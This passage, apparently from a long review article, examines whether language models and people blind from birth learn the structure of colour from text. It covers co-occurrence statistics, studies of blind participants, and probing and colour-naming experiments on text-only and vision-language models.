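| *red* and *blue* | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| *orange* and *blue* | −0.67 | 0.17 |

*Orange* is now more like *blue* than like *red*, although no fire or fruit has changed colour. The main reason is that *orange*, *blue* and *green* now resemble each other in rarely occurring near *army*. The Red Army took its name from the red of revolutionary flags, but its soldiers were not red, and the calculation treats *red army* exactly like *red fire*.

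In a large collection of text, *army* would be one column among thousands and would matter far less. But the political sense of *red* brings in many other words, such as *Soviet*, *communist* and *revolution*. A table of counts puts the cultural oppositions that Sahlins described, such as red for a loss and black for a profit, in the same rows as the colours of tomatoes and coal.

### How counts turn into a circle

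A table of PMI values is not yet a colour space, but some tables have a regularity that forces a particular shape on any embedding learned from them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work this out for word2vec and similar programs, which learn embeddings only from how often pairs of words occur together. Karkada and others had already shown that such embeddings store the strongest patterns in a table that is approximately the PMI table. The new paper adds an assumption called translation symmetry:

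$$p(i,j) = p(i)\,p(j)\,C(d_{ij})$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between words $i$ and $j$ on some scale, such as the calendar, and $C$ is a function of that distance alone. Under this assumption, *March* and *April* have the same value of $C$ as *August* and *September*, because both pairs are one month apart.

Four hues are enough to show why this produces a circle. In this example, *red*, *yellow*, *green* and *blue* are equally spaced around a circle, and the table has 1 for each word with itself, 0 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. We can give the words the coordinates (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), respectively. Multiplying the matching coordinates of any two words and adding the products then gives the table's entry for that pair. For example, *red* with *yellow* gives 0, and *red* with *green* gives −1. Two numbers per word therefore reproduce all sixteen entries, and plotting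 them puts the words on a circle in the right order.

Karkada and colleagues prove that, with more words, the coordinates are sines and cosines of a word's position on the scale. The slowest wave is the strongest and produces the circle, while faster, weaker waves add ripples. If the scale doesn't close on itself, as with historical years, the words form an open curve. The predicted shapes for months and years closely matched both the embeddings learned from Wikipedia and a large language model's internal representations.

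The researchers then removed from the Wikipedia table every co-occurrence of one month with another, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order. They left out *May*, which has other uses. The order survived in the rest of the vocabulary because, for example, *ski* occurs more with *December* and *beach* more with *August*. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen* did not help.

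Their explanation uses a hidden variable, the time of year $t$. Each seasonal word $i$ has a time $t_i$ when writers are most likely to use it:

$$p(i \mid t) = p(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr)$$

The function $g$ is highest at 0 and falls off on both sides. If the season is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year makes their co-occurrence depend only on how far apart $t_i$ and $t_j$ are. Translation symmetry follows here from the cycle of the seasons, which is outside language but affects what people write about, so we don't need to assume the symmetry as a fact about language.

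The hue of the thing under discussion could play the same part for colour words. Karkada and colleagues mention that other researchers have found a colour wheel in language models, which they consider a similar case, but they did not test it. Colour words probably fit the theory less neatly than months. Months are evenly spaced and people use them in similar ways, whereas *red* has many more uses than *turquoise*, and "red, white and blue" groups colour words for reasons unrelated to hue.

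The theory also suggests that an isolated idiom shouldn't disturb the colour circle much, because it changes only a few cells while thousands of words carry the pattern. But politics is itself a variable that affects many words, so by the same reasoning the political sense of *red* should be about as hard to remove as its colour.

The paper describes a model's colour wheel as "a form of perceptual grounding". This use of "grounding" is looser than the philosophical one, since the model is connected to hue only through other people's words.

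### Learning the colour circle from talk

People blind from birth also have to learn about colour from what others say. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought they could not learn much this way. In his example, someone who had learned that marigolds are yellow might think *yellow* was the name of their texture.

Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper tested this in a study first reported in 1975. As Marmor describes it, six adults blind from birth and 14 with normal sight judged the similarity of all 36 pairs of nine colour names. Shepard and Cooper then used multidimensional scaling, which maps items so that those judged more similar lie closer together. The sighted people's judgements produced a circle that ran red, orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple, violet. The blind people's judgements produced two loose clusters, warm colours and cool colours, much like those in the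 invented table of counts, but varied a good deal from person to person.

The later report, Shepard and Cooper's *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), adds a comparison with colour-blind people. When these participants judged actual colours, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green, as expected, but the full circle returned when they judged only the names. They evidently knew from language that red and green are far apart, although the two colours looked similar to them. The judgements of a rod monochromat, a person who sees no hues, were also fairly close to normal. The totally blind participants all fell outside the normal range, but some overlapped with the colour-blind.

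Marmor's own experiment was larger, and its results were more favourable to the blind. She tested 16 students who had been totally blind since the age of six months or earlier, 16 who had lost their sight later, at about 15 on average, and 16 who could see. They ranked the same 36 pairs, and each group's rankings produced a colour circle. The group blind since infancy made only two mistakes in the order, swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet.

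However, a circle fitted their judgements much less well. The two-dimensional map accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the sighted group's rankings, 72 per cent in the late-blind group's and 44 per cent in the early-blind group's. Some of the early-blind students had nearly normal rankings, but the group's map explained only 8 per cent of the variation in one student's rankings.

Memorising the rainbow does not seem enough to explain the students' colour circle. Five of the 16 said that they had used the spectrum or something like it, but their circle was no better than that of the ten who said that they hadn't. A memorised rainbow would also give only a line, with red and violet at opposite ends. To turn that line into a circle, one has to know that purple lies between red and blue, which dictionaries state. When Marmor asked where their knowledge came from, the students mentioned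 chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress for sighted people.

Later work mostly agrees with her. Saysani (2017), in *How the Blind "See" Colour*, found that people blind from birth and people who lost their sight later both produced maps that approximated the colour circle. Saysani also repeated the comparison with colour-blind people. Their red–green dimension collapsed when they judged plain colour cards, but reappeared when the cards also showed the colours' names. Shepard and Cooper's more negative result for blind people may be because they tested only six people, one of the explanations Marmor suggests.

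Talk also conveys what colours are supposed to be like. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who became blind early in life judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. In Saysani's *How the Blind Hear Colour* (2019), people blind from birth matched musical tones to colour names much as sighted people did, except that they did not distinguish red from green. In 2021, Jeroen van Paridon, Qiawen Liu and Gary Lupyan looked for the source of such associations and recovered links between colours and adjectives from word embeddings, so at least some of these associations are present in text and could be learned from language.

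Brain scans suggest that blind people store this knowledge differently. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that when people judged how similar colour words are, brain activity reflected the similarity in a visual area in sighted people, but in language-related areas in blind people. Alfonso Caramazza, whose team compared blind and sighted volunteers, told Harvard's news service (2019) that in people born blind, the responses to *red* were in the same places as the responses to *justice*. This fits the idea that they learn *red* as an abstract word, though we can infer little about what someone knows from where their brain responds.

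### The colours of particular things

Knowing how colours relate to one another is different from knowing what colour a hippopotamus is. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The researchers worked out how often people in each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then compared the groups.

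| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The index in the last column is higher when people use few words and agree on them. Blind people did worst on colour, although sighted people find it the easiest to describe. If blind people learned how animals look mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Sighted people made a white pile with polar bears, sheep and swans and a pink one with pigs and flamingos, but the blind group's sorting showed no such piles. On average, a blind person's colour sorting had a correlation of only 0.12 with the sighted group's and 0.18 with other blind people's, so the blind group had not settled on a shared but mistaken scheme either.

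When sorting animals by colour, blind people partly grouped them by biological kinship (a correlation of 0.21), while sighted people did not (0.03). Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. This works well for shape but fails for colour, because animals of the same kind can differ in colour, as swans and crows do.

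Some researchers think statistics play a larger part. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including Lupyan, who explain this kind of learning by which words occur together. *Yellow* and *ripe* both occur with *banana*, so a listener can connect them. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) analysed a body of text and argued that sighted people's language is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. If they are right, the poor result for colour may be due more to what people leave unsaid than to how blind people learn. The sorting experiment can't separate these explanations, because people would struggle to learn a fact that nobody mentions whether they learned by tracking which words occur together or by remembering what they were told.

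Questions about why things have their colours gave a very different result. In 2021 Judy Kim and her colleagues tested 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people, as Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. Both groups thought that two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars, because a stop sign's colour is part of its function. The researchers also described imaginary objects on a remote island and asked whether another object of the same sort would have the same colour, a question whose answer nobody could have memorised. Indiana Public Media reports that the two groups' judgements were identical.

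Blind people can understand why an animal might have a certain colour and still be wrong about which colour it has. One blind participant thought polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. Hauptman and colleagues mention a study in which half of the blind participants, but all of the sighted ones, called bananas yellow and polar bears white.

In their own experiment, Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and extra colours were useful for only one of the two. Both groups expected that one to have more colours. A separate group had rated how much colour helped each object do its job, and these ratings predicted the answers of blind (0.82) and sighted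 (0.84) participants about equally well. Blind participants often explained their answers by what the maker wanted, such as to catch a child's attention with bright colours.

Facts about colour therefore transfer well through words when they follow from other things a listener already knows, such as the order of the hues or the reasons for painting a sign. Arbitrary pairings of a colour with a thing transfer badly unless people state them often. Most blind people know that school buses are yellow, presumably because they have heard it many times.

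People who learn a fact about colour from words may still use it less than people who can see colour. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind and sighted people's judgements of how similar everyday objects are correlated above 0.88. Blind people nevertheless took less account of colour, even when they knew that bananas are yellow. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* adds that when that study's participants sorted fruit and vegetables, the blind participants did not use colour.

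### Why a blind speaker is not a text-only model

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) relate these results to language models. They compare a model that learns from text with a person born blind, who learns from language how animals look but learns their colour least well. They argue that text contains words and the relations among them, and that the rest of a word's content comes from the senses of whoever reads or hears it.

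A blind person has most of those senses. She feels the heat of a fire and the cool of wet grass, so when people call red a warm colour, she knows what warmth is. This, as well as language, might help explain the two clusters in Shepard and Cooper's results. Locke reported that a blind man thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. The comparison may be idiosyncratic, but a text-only model has only sentences about trumpets, and no sound, to compare scarlet with.

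A blind person also learns about colour from other people. Someone can hand her a jumper and tell her it is red, so she has the word and the thing together, even though she can't see the colour that connects them. She also has reasons to care about colour, because people will judge what she wears. *Non-visual colour* reports interviews with 11 people who were blind or could not see colour, all of whom had detailed knowledge of it. A blind person also has a human brain, and Shepard and Cooper list innate structure, along with visual experience and language, among the things that might contribute to how people represent colours. If some readiness to arrange colours in a circle is inborn, a blind person could have it without ever having seen a colour.

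These differences weaken the argument that a model must be able to learn the colour circle from words because blind people do. Blind people may also have had help from touch, social contact or biology. Marmor's students do show that talk contains enough information for a human learner, a weaker claim but still important because Locke would have denied it.

Blind people are bad at the colours of animals, but language models need not be, because they learn from far more text. By Xie and Alanwar's figures, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, which is three to five orders of magnitude less than a large language model's training text. A fact that a blind person hears twice and forgets may occur thousands of times in that text. A model can therefore store the colour of each object separately, whereas a blind person has to infer it.

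Hauptman and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner directly by giving their questions to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its colourfulness estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people, while individual blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 with the sighted group's. One of its answers, for scrapbooking tape, was very unlike a human's.

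## Do text-trained models divide colour as people do?

Marmor's students showed that talk about colour contains enough information for a person to work out the colour circle, but a language model might still fail to learn it. Researchers have tested this by measuring how colour words are arranged inside a model and by giving models colours to compare or name. The first approach requires a way to compare a model's internal numbers with human vision, and the second requires a way to present colours in text. How the colours are presented affects what the answers show.

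### Two tables of similarities

An embedding can contain a thousand numbers and a CIELAB point has only three, so the two can't be compared directly. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares two tables instead. One lists how similar each pair of colour words is inside the model, and the other lists how close the same two colours are in CIELAB. If the model has learned the structure of colour, both tables should rank the pairs in much the same order.

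Kendall's tau measures how far they do. For every two entries, we check whether both tables put the same one higher. If the tables agree on $C$ of these comparisons and disagree on $D$, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Among *red*, *orange* and *blue*, red and orange are the closest pair in CIELAB, red and blue come next, and orange and blue are furthest apart. Suppose that phrases like *Red Army* have led a model to treat orange and blue as the most similar pair, then red and orange, then red and blue. Both rankings put red closer to orange than to blue, but they disagree on the other two comparisons, so $\tau = (1-2)/3 \approx -0.33$.

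In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used this method on three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These learn by filling in missing words or spotting replaced ones, rather than by predicting the next word. The human data came from a survey in which 51 speakers of American English gave each of the 330 chips a one-word name. The researchers kept the 18 most common names, which form 153 pairs. These names include all the basic colour terms and a few others, such as *turquoise* and *maroon*. The researchers located each name in CIELAB by averaging the positions of the chips given that name.

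A model's layers change a word's embedding depending on the sentence it appears in, so the researchers also had to choose sentences for the colour words. In one version they took sentences at random from the web. In another they put every colour word into the same simple frames, such as "the skirt is red" and "i have a red skirt", so that differences between the embeddings would come from the colour words alone.

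Most of the correlations fell between 0.1 and 0.3. BERT's best layer reached 0.24 in the simple sentences, so the two tables agreed on about 62 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours among the words, the correlation was no longer distinguishable from zero. The match is therefore real but modest, and it came mainly from broad groups of colours. In both BERT and CIELAB, *violet* is near *purple*, *lavender* and *pink* and far from *olive* and *black*, but the order within such groups was not consistently the same. These broad groups somewhat resemble the warm and cool clusters that Shepard and Cooper found in blind people's judgements.

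The best correlation rose with model size, from 0.08 in the smallest version of BERT to 0.24 in the largest. But fastText, a much simpler program that learns a single fixed embedding for each word, reached 0.23. Even a table of PMI values, based on the three words on either side of each colour word, reached 0.17. Most of the colour structure in these models is therefore already present in co-occurrence statistics.

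Abdou and colleagues also found that colour words matched CIELAB less well if they often occur in fixed phrases, such as *Red Army* and *Black Death*, and better if they describe many different nouns. Sentences that state a thing's colour outright, such as "the banana is yellow", gave no particular advantage. These findings are weak because they rest on only 18 words, but they fit the idea that a model learns colour from the variety of things people describe and that set phrases hinder this learning.

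### What a linear probe can borrow

A second test by Abdou and colleagues gave much higher scores, but these are harder to interpret. The test used a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number in an embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results, to predict a colour's CIELAB coordinates. Researchers choose the weights that work best on part of the data, then test them on the rest. If such a simple formula can predict the colour, the embedding must contain the information in an accessible form.

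Eighteen colour words are very few examples for fitting such a formula, and Abdou and colleagues fitted it to the 330 chips instead. A chip has no embedding, so they made one by averaging the embeddings of the words people used for it, weighted by how many people used each word. If 40 people called a chip *blue* and 10 called it *green*, its embedding was four parts *blue* to one part *green*.

The probe's score is the share of the variation in colour that it explains, minus the share it explains after the researchers shuffle the colours among the chips. The table shows the scores beside the correlations. For BERT and ELECTRA, the figures come from the best layer and the simple sentences.

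| Source of the word embeddings | Kendall's tau | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence counts (PMI) | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |

All the probe scores are high and nearly equal, probably because they depend mostly on the human naming data rather than the embeddings. Replacing the embeddings for *blue* and *green* with the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contain no information about colour, gives the chip in the example (0.8, 0.2). From other chips, the probe can learn which colour goes with each number and place this one four-fifths of the way from green to blue. That is roughly right, because people disagree about a chip in proportion to how close it lies to a boundary.

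The same reasoning works for all 18 words. Let $N$ be the table of naming proportions, with a row for each chip and a column for each word, and let $E$ contain the words' embeddings, one per row. The chips' embeddings are then $NE$, and a probe with weights $W$ predicts the colours

$$(NE)W = N(EW)$$

The product $EW$ assigns three coordinates to each word. Each embedding contains far more than 18 numbers, so unless one word's embedding is an exact weighted sum of the others, weights $W$ exist that give the words any set of coordinates. The probe can therefore predict colours as well as the naming proportions allow, whatever information the embeddings contain.

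This argument rests on the design of the probe, not on an experimental result. However, Abdou and colleagues' method penalises large weights and so favours some choices of $W$ over others, which means a better arrangement of the words can still raise the score somewhat. That might account for the small lead of BERT and ELECTRA. Shuffling the colours among the chips does not guard against the problem, because it also breaks the link between colours and names. A better control would swap the embeddings among the words, so that *red* had the embedding of *green*, and leave the naming data unchanged. If the score stayed near 0.75, the text would have contributed very little to it.

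The argument does not affect the correlations, which use naming data only to locate each word in CIELAB. This makes them better evidence about the models, though they are much less impressive.

Abdou and colleagues also find that warm colours such as red and yellow match CIELAB better than cool ones. They suggest that the bias towards warm colours that Gibson and his co-authors found in colour naming has reached the models through text. But English speakers call a large part of the chart simply *green* or *blue*. Two chips that everybody calls *green* get the same embedding, however different they look, so the probe has to predict the same colour for both. It would therefore do worse on cool colours with any embeddings. The suggestion may still be right, since the correlations for individual words also favour warm colours on average, although *violet* and *purple* are among the words that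 match best.

### Longer colour names and newer models

People often describe colours with more than one word. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected 953,522 colours with their descriptions from a website where anyone can name a colour. The descriptions are up to five words long and include *mustard taxi yellow* and *rotten meat red*. In this test each description has its own embedding and its own colour, so a probe can't benefit from how people divided their votes among a few words.

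The match with colour space was low, and it fell further as the descriptions became more subjective. With BERT, the probe scored about 0.40 on descriptions that contained a colour word and 0.38 on the others. Scores in the two studies are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a drop of this size if naming data had inflated the earlier scores. FastText again did comparatively well.

Loyola and colleagues suggest that models may need grounding to handle such descriptions. But a simpler explanation for a low score may be that the descriptions don't determine a colour. Sighted readers would probably choose quite different shades for *mysterious skyscape* too. Without knowing how well people do at this task, we can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the models' lack of sight.

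In a second experiment, the models completed sentences such as "rotten meat red is … than ripe red pepper", where the right answer is *darker*. They saw some completed examples first, then ranked 81 comparatives. They often ranked the right word first, and they did about as well on subjective descriptions as on plain ones. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned some structure from language but can't translate it into colours. They may be right, but many descriptions contain words that hint at the answer, such as *light* or *dark*. If *darker* and *lighter* are usually the right answers, a model could also do well by always ranking them near the top.

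*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that more recent work has found similar structure in other models. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined where in a model this structure occurs. On two of the paper's three datasets, the match with CIELAB peaked within the first six layers and had dropped by about 80 per cent by the last layer. The match was stronger for descriptions that contained a basic colour term than for figurative ones. On the Munsell chips, it was better overall and lasted through more layers.

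The paper attributes the drop to the model's purpose, which is to predict the next word. The last layers prepare that prediction, and the resemblance between red and orange seldom helps with it. After "she wore a red", the likely next words include *dress* and *coat*, and they are much the same after "she wore an orange". A single figure for how well a model matches human colour vision can therefore be misleading, because the match depends heavily on the layer.

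### Typing a colour

A model's internal representations of colour words may be arranged somewhat like the colours themselves without the model being able to use that arrangement. Researchers test whether it can by asking it questions about colours. They can't show a text-only model a colour chip, so they type a hex code, which web designers use to specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should mix. For example, #ff5700 is a reddish orange, with the maximum amount of red (*ff*), about a third of the maximum green (*57*) and no blue (*00*).

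In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colours were on a scale from 0 to 1. They did the same for pitch, loudness, consonants, taste and timbre (the difference in sound between a flute and a cello, for example), so four of the six "modalities" are aspects of hearing. Each question included three examples of real human ratings. The table gives the highest correlation they report between the models' answers and human data in each domain, where 1 is a perfect match.

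| What people compared | What the model received | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | frequency in hertz | 0.92 |
| Loudness | level in decibels | 0.89 |
| Colour | hex code | 0.89 |
| Consonants | phonetic symbol | 0.57 |
| Taste | name of the flavour | 0.54 |
| Timbre | name of the instrument | 0.42 |

The model's ratings of colours produced the familiar colour wheel. Marjieh and colleagues regard such results as a lower limit on how much perceptual information language contains.

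But the models received numbers in the three domains with high correlations, and words or symbols in the three with lower ones. A tone of 74 decibels is closer in loudness to one of 73 than to one of 71, and a program can work this out by subtraction. Subtraction can't explain everything, though, because the models also rated notes an octave apart as similar. Such notes sound alike to Western listeners although their frequencies are far apart, and the models presumably learned this from texts about music. The results for consonants are also better than they look, since people's own ratings correlated with each other at only 0.46. Still, comparing flavours is the task closest to learning about perception from ordinary language, and the models did only moderately well at it.

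In a second study, the models and human volunteers named each of the 330 chips, choosing from a list of 15 names. Marjieh and colleagues measured their agreement with an index that is 1 when two people or groups sort the chips identically and about 0 when they agree only by chance. On the English task, GPT-3 scored 0.39, GPT-3.5 0.50 and GPT-4 0.59. Two groups of English speakers, tested in different ways, scored about 0.75 against each other. GPT-4 differed most obviously from people in its use of *turquoise*, which it chose for 46 chips and people chose for 15.

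When the researchers asked in Russian, GPT-4 divided the same codes differently. It used *siniy* (darker blue) for 18 chips and *goluboy* (lighter blue) for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. The Russian list offered two words for blue, and GPT-4 seems to have learned roughly how Russian speakers use them. It has learned more than one convention for dividing colour, and it switches between them with the language of the question. Marjieh and colleagues see the result as support for the idea that language can reshape perception. It is weaker evidence for that, because GPT-4 received the same code in either language and the task did not measure whether the colours themselves appeared different to it.

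A model can also agree with people on which colours are alike but not on what those colours call to mind. Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024), in *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*, compared OpenAI's models with more than 12,000 Japanese participants, who had picked the words for tastes, emotions, landscapes and other things that best suited each of 17 colours. The models' choices separated the colours in much the same way as people's. But for a typical question, even the best model, GPT-4o, chose the word people picked most often about half the time, compared with one time in ten for random guessing. The models did especially badly on emotions.

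### The English colour map in 39 models

Whether a model divides colour as English speakers do depends heavily on the model. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested 39 models from six families: Gemini, Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Olmo and GPT-2. They asked each model to name the 330 chips one at a time, in random order, choosing from 14 English colour words. They gave each colour as sRGB values, three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue, which contain the same information as a hex code. They then compared each model's map of the chart with that of English speakers, and measured its complexity and accuracy as Zaslavsky and her colleagues had for human languages.

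Many of the models failed, either producing no coherent categories or making fewer effective distinctions than English. No model matched English perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma came close. Within a family, larger models usually did better, as did instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on examples of requests and suitable answers. Neither size nor tuning guaranteed success, since the instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters was still some way from the English system.

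The largest instruction-tuned Olmo and one of the Qwen models divided the chart more like speakers of Mayoruna, one of the languages in the World Color Survey, than like English speakers. Their training data are unlikely to contain much Mayoruna. Imel and Zaslavsky think that such models may have human-like colour categories even though they don't draw the English distinctions. This is possible, but a coarse division of the chart into a few compact regions will resemble some language in a survey of 110, so a single resemblance is not strong evidence.

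These failures are surprising, because English text is full of colour words and the models have billions of parameters. Perhaps the models knew the words but could not connect them with the numbers. Olmo's developers have released versions of the model from different points in its training, so Imel and Zaslavsky could follow how it learned. Its match with English improved only slightly during the main stage of training, on up to 6 trillion tokens, then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage.

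In their main text, Imel and Zaslavsky call this the instruction-tuning stage and treat the jump as evidence that instruction tuning matters. But according to their appendix, the second stage also used high-quality and academic texts, so any of these could have caused the jump. Olmo was also the only model whose training they followed. Such a sudden improvement after trillions of tokens suggests that Olmo had already learned most of what it needed and then became able to use it to answer questions. If so, a poor score on the naming task is weak evidence about what a model has learned from text. All 39 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may not share these failures.

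### Chains of made-up words

A model that names colours as English speakers do may only be copying them. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore used language models in a version of an experiment by Jing Xu and colleagues, in which people passed on invented colour words. Their version relies on in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

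The first prompt pairs randomly chosen colours with nonsense words such as *tovo* and *feglu*, giving six examples for each word in the vocabulary. It refers to the three numbers for each colour as "features", without mentioning colour, and the model has to choose a label for another set of features. Once the model has labelled all 330 chips, a random sample of its answers becomes the examples for the next round, and this repeats for up to 13 rounds. For vocabularies of two to six words, the model's chains start with the same examples as the human chains.

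Imel and Zaslavsky tried this with four large models that had done comparatively well at naming. In all four, the random vocabularies became more efficient and more like human languages, mostly within about four rounds. Only Gemini 2.0 produced vocabularies across the whole range of complexity found in human languages. The other three ended up with simple ones. Four smaller models did far worse, with 19 of their 20 chains ending in one word that covered all the colours.

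Imel and Zaslavsky first ran the sideways-shift test on each final vocabulary. Shifting made Gemini's vocabularies less efficient and less like human ones, so its categories were tied to particular hues, but the results for the other models were less clear. They then replaced the model with a rule that gives every colour the label of the nearest example, measured by sRGB numbers. In the chains with 14 words, Gemini did better than this rule and the other three models did worse. The open-weight models' progress in these chains is therefore evidence, at most, that they group similar numbers together.

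Gemini's result needs a different explanation. Imel and Zaslavsky argue that Gemini has an inbuilt tendency towards efficient categories and is not just imitating its training data. The made-up words rule out direct copying, but Gemini may still have recognised the features as colours, treated *tovo* as a word for reddish ones, and so used categories it had learned from human languages. The same may be true of the people in the human chains.

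A further experiment makes it more likely that Gemini recognised the colours. Imel and Zaslavsky gave it pairs of numbers describing circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini had difficulty with these numbers, although they are as easy to order as colour coordinates. When it saw pictures of the circles instead, it developed compact categories. Imel and Zaslavsky point out that colours, unlike these circles, often appear online as both text and images. If a general tendency towards efficient categories were enough, Gemini should have managed with the numbers too.

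### What the codes already contain

Colour codes have a geometry of their own. In sRGB, pure red is (1, 0, 0), a typical orange is (1, 0.65, 0) and pure blue is (0, 0, 1). The distance from red to orange is 0.65, and from red to blue it is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$$

A program that had never encountered a colour word could work out which colours are similar by comparing the numbers in their codes. So when a model is given the codes for red and orange and rates them as similar, it may have learned this from how people write about flames and sunsets, or it may just have compared the numbers.

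The geometry of the colour codes also reflects human vision, because screens mix three coloured lights to suit the eye's three kinds of colour receptor. A model that reads these codes gets some of the structure of the human visual system from them. If its categories resemble human ones, they are partly constrained by facts about vision, but those facts reached the model through an engineering standard rather than through the ordinary use of words.

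A model has to learn from text where red stops and orange begins, because the geometry of colour codes does not determine it. Web pages about design list thousands of codes beside their names, which gives a model a much more direct way to learn this than text about tomatoes and bricks does. These pairs work rather like anchors, except that they connect a word with a code instead of a colour.

One test separates knowledge of colour from familiarity with the codes. Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the naming task with their four best models but gave the colours as CIELAB coordinates. All four did much worse, and their categories became patchy. They report that Marjieh and colleagues had found the same with other models. CIELAB is closer to human colour vision than the original codes are. If the models had a general grasp of colour and used the numbers only to identify each colour, changing the notation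 should have mattered less.

This result may mostly reflect how rare CIELAB coordinates are in text, although Imel and Zaslavsky think it reveals an important difference between how models and people represent colour. The basic prompt gave three numbers without saying which system they belonged to, and in the tests on Olmo, adding "rgb=" before the numbers improved the answers. Few people with normal colour vision could name a colour from its CIELAB coordinates either. The test does show that success with sRGB codes depends on the codes, so that success can't show how much colour structure a model has learned from ordinary descriptions. The comparisons of colour words inside models are better evidence on that point because they involve no codes, but they found a much weaker match.

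### Models that have seen colours

Some of the most successful models also learned from images. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma came closest to the English colour map, and according to Imel and Zaslavsky's list of models, both can take pictures as input, whereas the Llama and Qwen models in their chains accept only text. The results for Gemini and Gemma therefore don't show what can be learned from text alone. Images are not sufficient, since the Gemma model did no better than the text-only ones in the chains. They may not be necessary either, but none of these comparisons holds everything else constant.

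Several findings suggest that images add little. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave coloured squares to the models that accept images, the smaller models improved but the larger ones did not, and some got worse. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, but Marjieh and colleagues found that its advantage over the older models was no greater for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16) or taste (0.16). They attribute the advantage to better training on text. In preliminary tests, Abdou and colleagues found no major difference between text-only models and two early models that combined text with images or video.

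However, a large model that does equally well with codes and with coloured squares may have learned what the codes look like during training, from images with their codes written beside them. To settle this, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without, and compare how they name colours.

If seeing colours were enough to produce human categories, vision-language models, which take both images and text, should have those categories whatever text they learned from. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models on plain coloured squares. On the 111 chips that people name most consistently, the models gave the human answer between 83 and 100 per cent of the time. On all 330 chips, their answers matched those of two computer models of human colour naming only 64 to 83 per cent of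 the time. So they name typical reds and greens much as people do, and differ from people mostly on the colours in between.

When Gomez-Villa and colleagues let the models name 957 colours freely, all the models shared a core of 21 English terms, which made up about two-thirds of their answers. The researchers take this to suggest that the terms are perceptual categories that emerge naturally from training on images and text. But the models learned from captions by people who already used these words, so we would expect the models to agree even if the categories came entirely from the captions.

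The results in other languages fit that explanation better. Gomez-Villa and colleagues translated the question into nine languages and counted the colour terms that all the models used in each. They found 22 in Chinese and 13 in Spanish, but only six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. They attribute the difference to how much of each language was in the training data. Vision is an unlikely cause, since French speakers do not see fewer colours than Chinese speakers, and each model processes images with the same component whatever the language of the question. The weakest model can also lower the count, because a term is excluded if even one model fails to use it.

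One comparison, meant to isolate the contribution of language, used four versions of the vision-language model InternVL. All four had the same image-processing part and training strategy, but their language models ranged from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The versions differed noticeably in which colour words they tended to use and how often they used the common ones, even though all four received the same pictures of colours.

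## Where do learned categories follow the text and not the world?

A model that links *tomato* with *red* may have learned the colour of tomatoes or only how people write about them. Tomatoes are usually red and writers usually call them red, so the link fits either explanation. The same ambiguity affects any agreement between a model and human colour judgements. To find out whether a model tracks the text or the world, researchers need cases where the two disagree.

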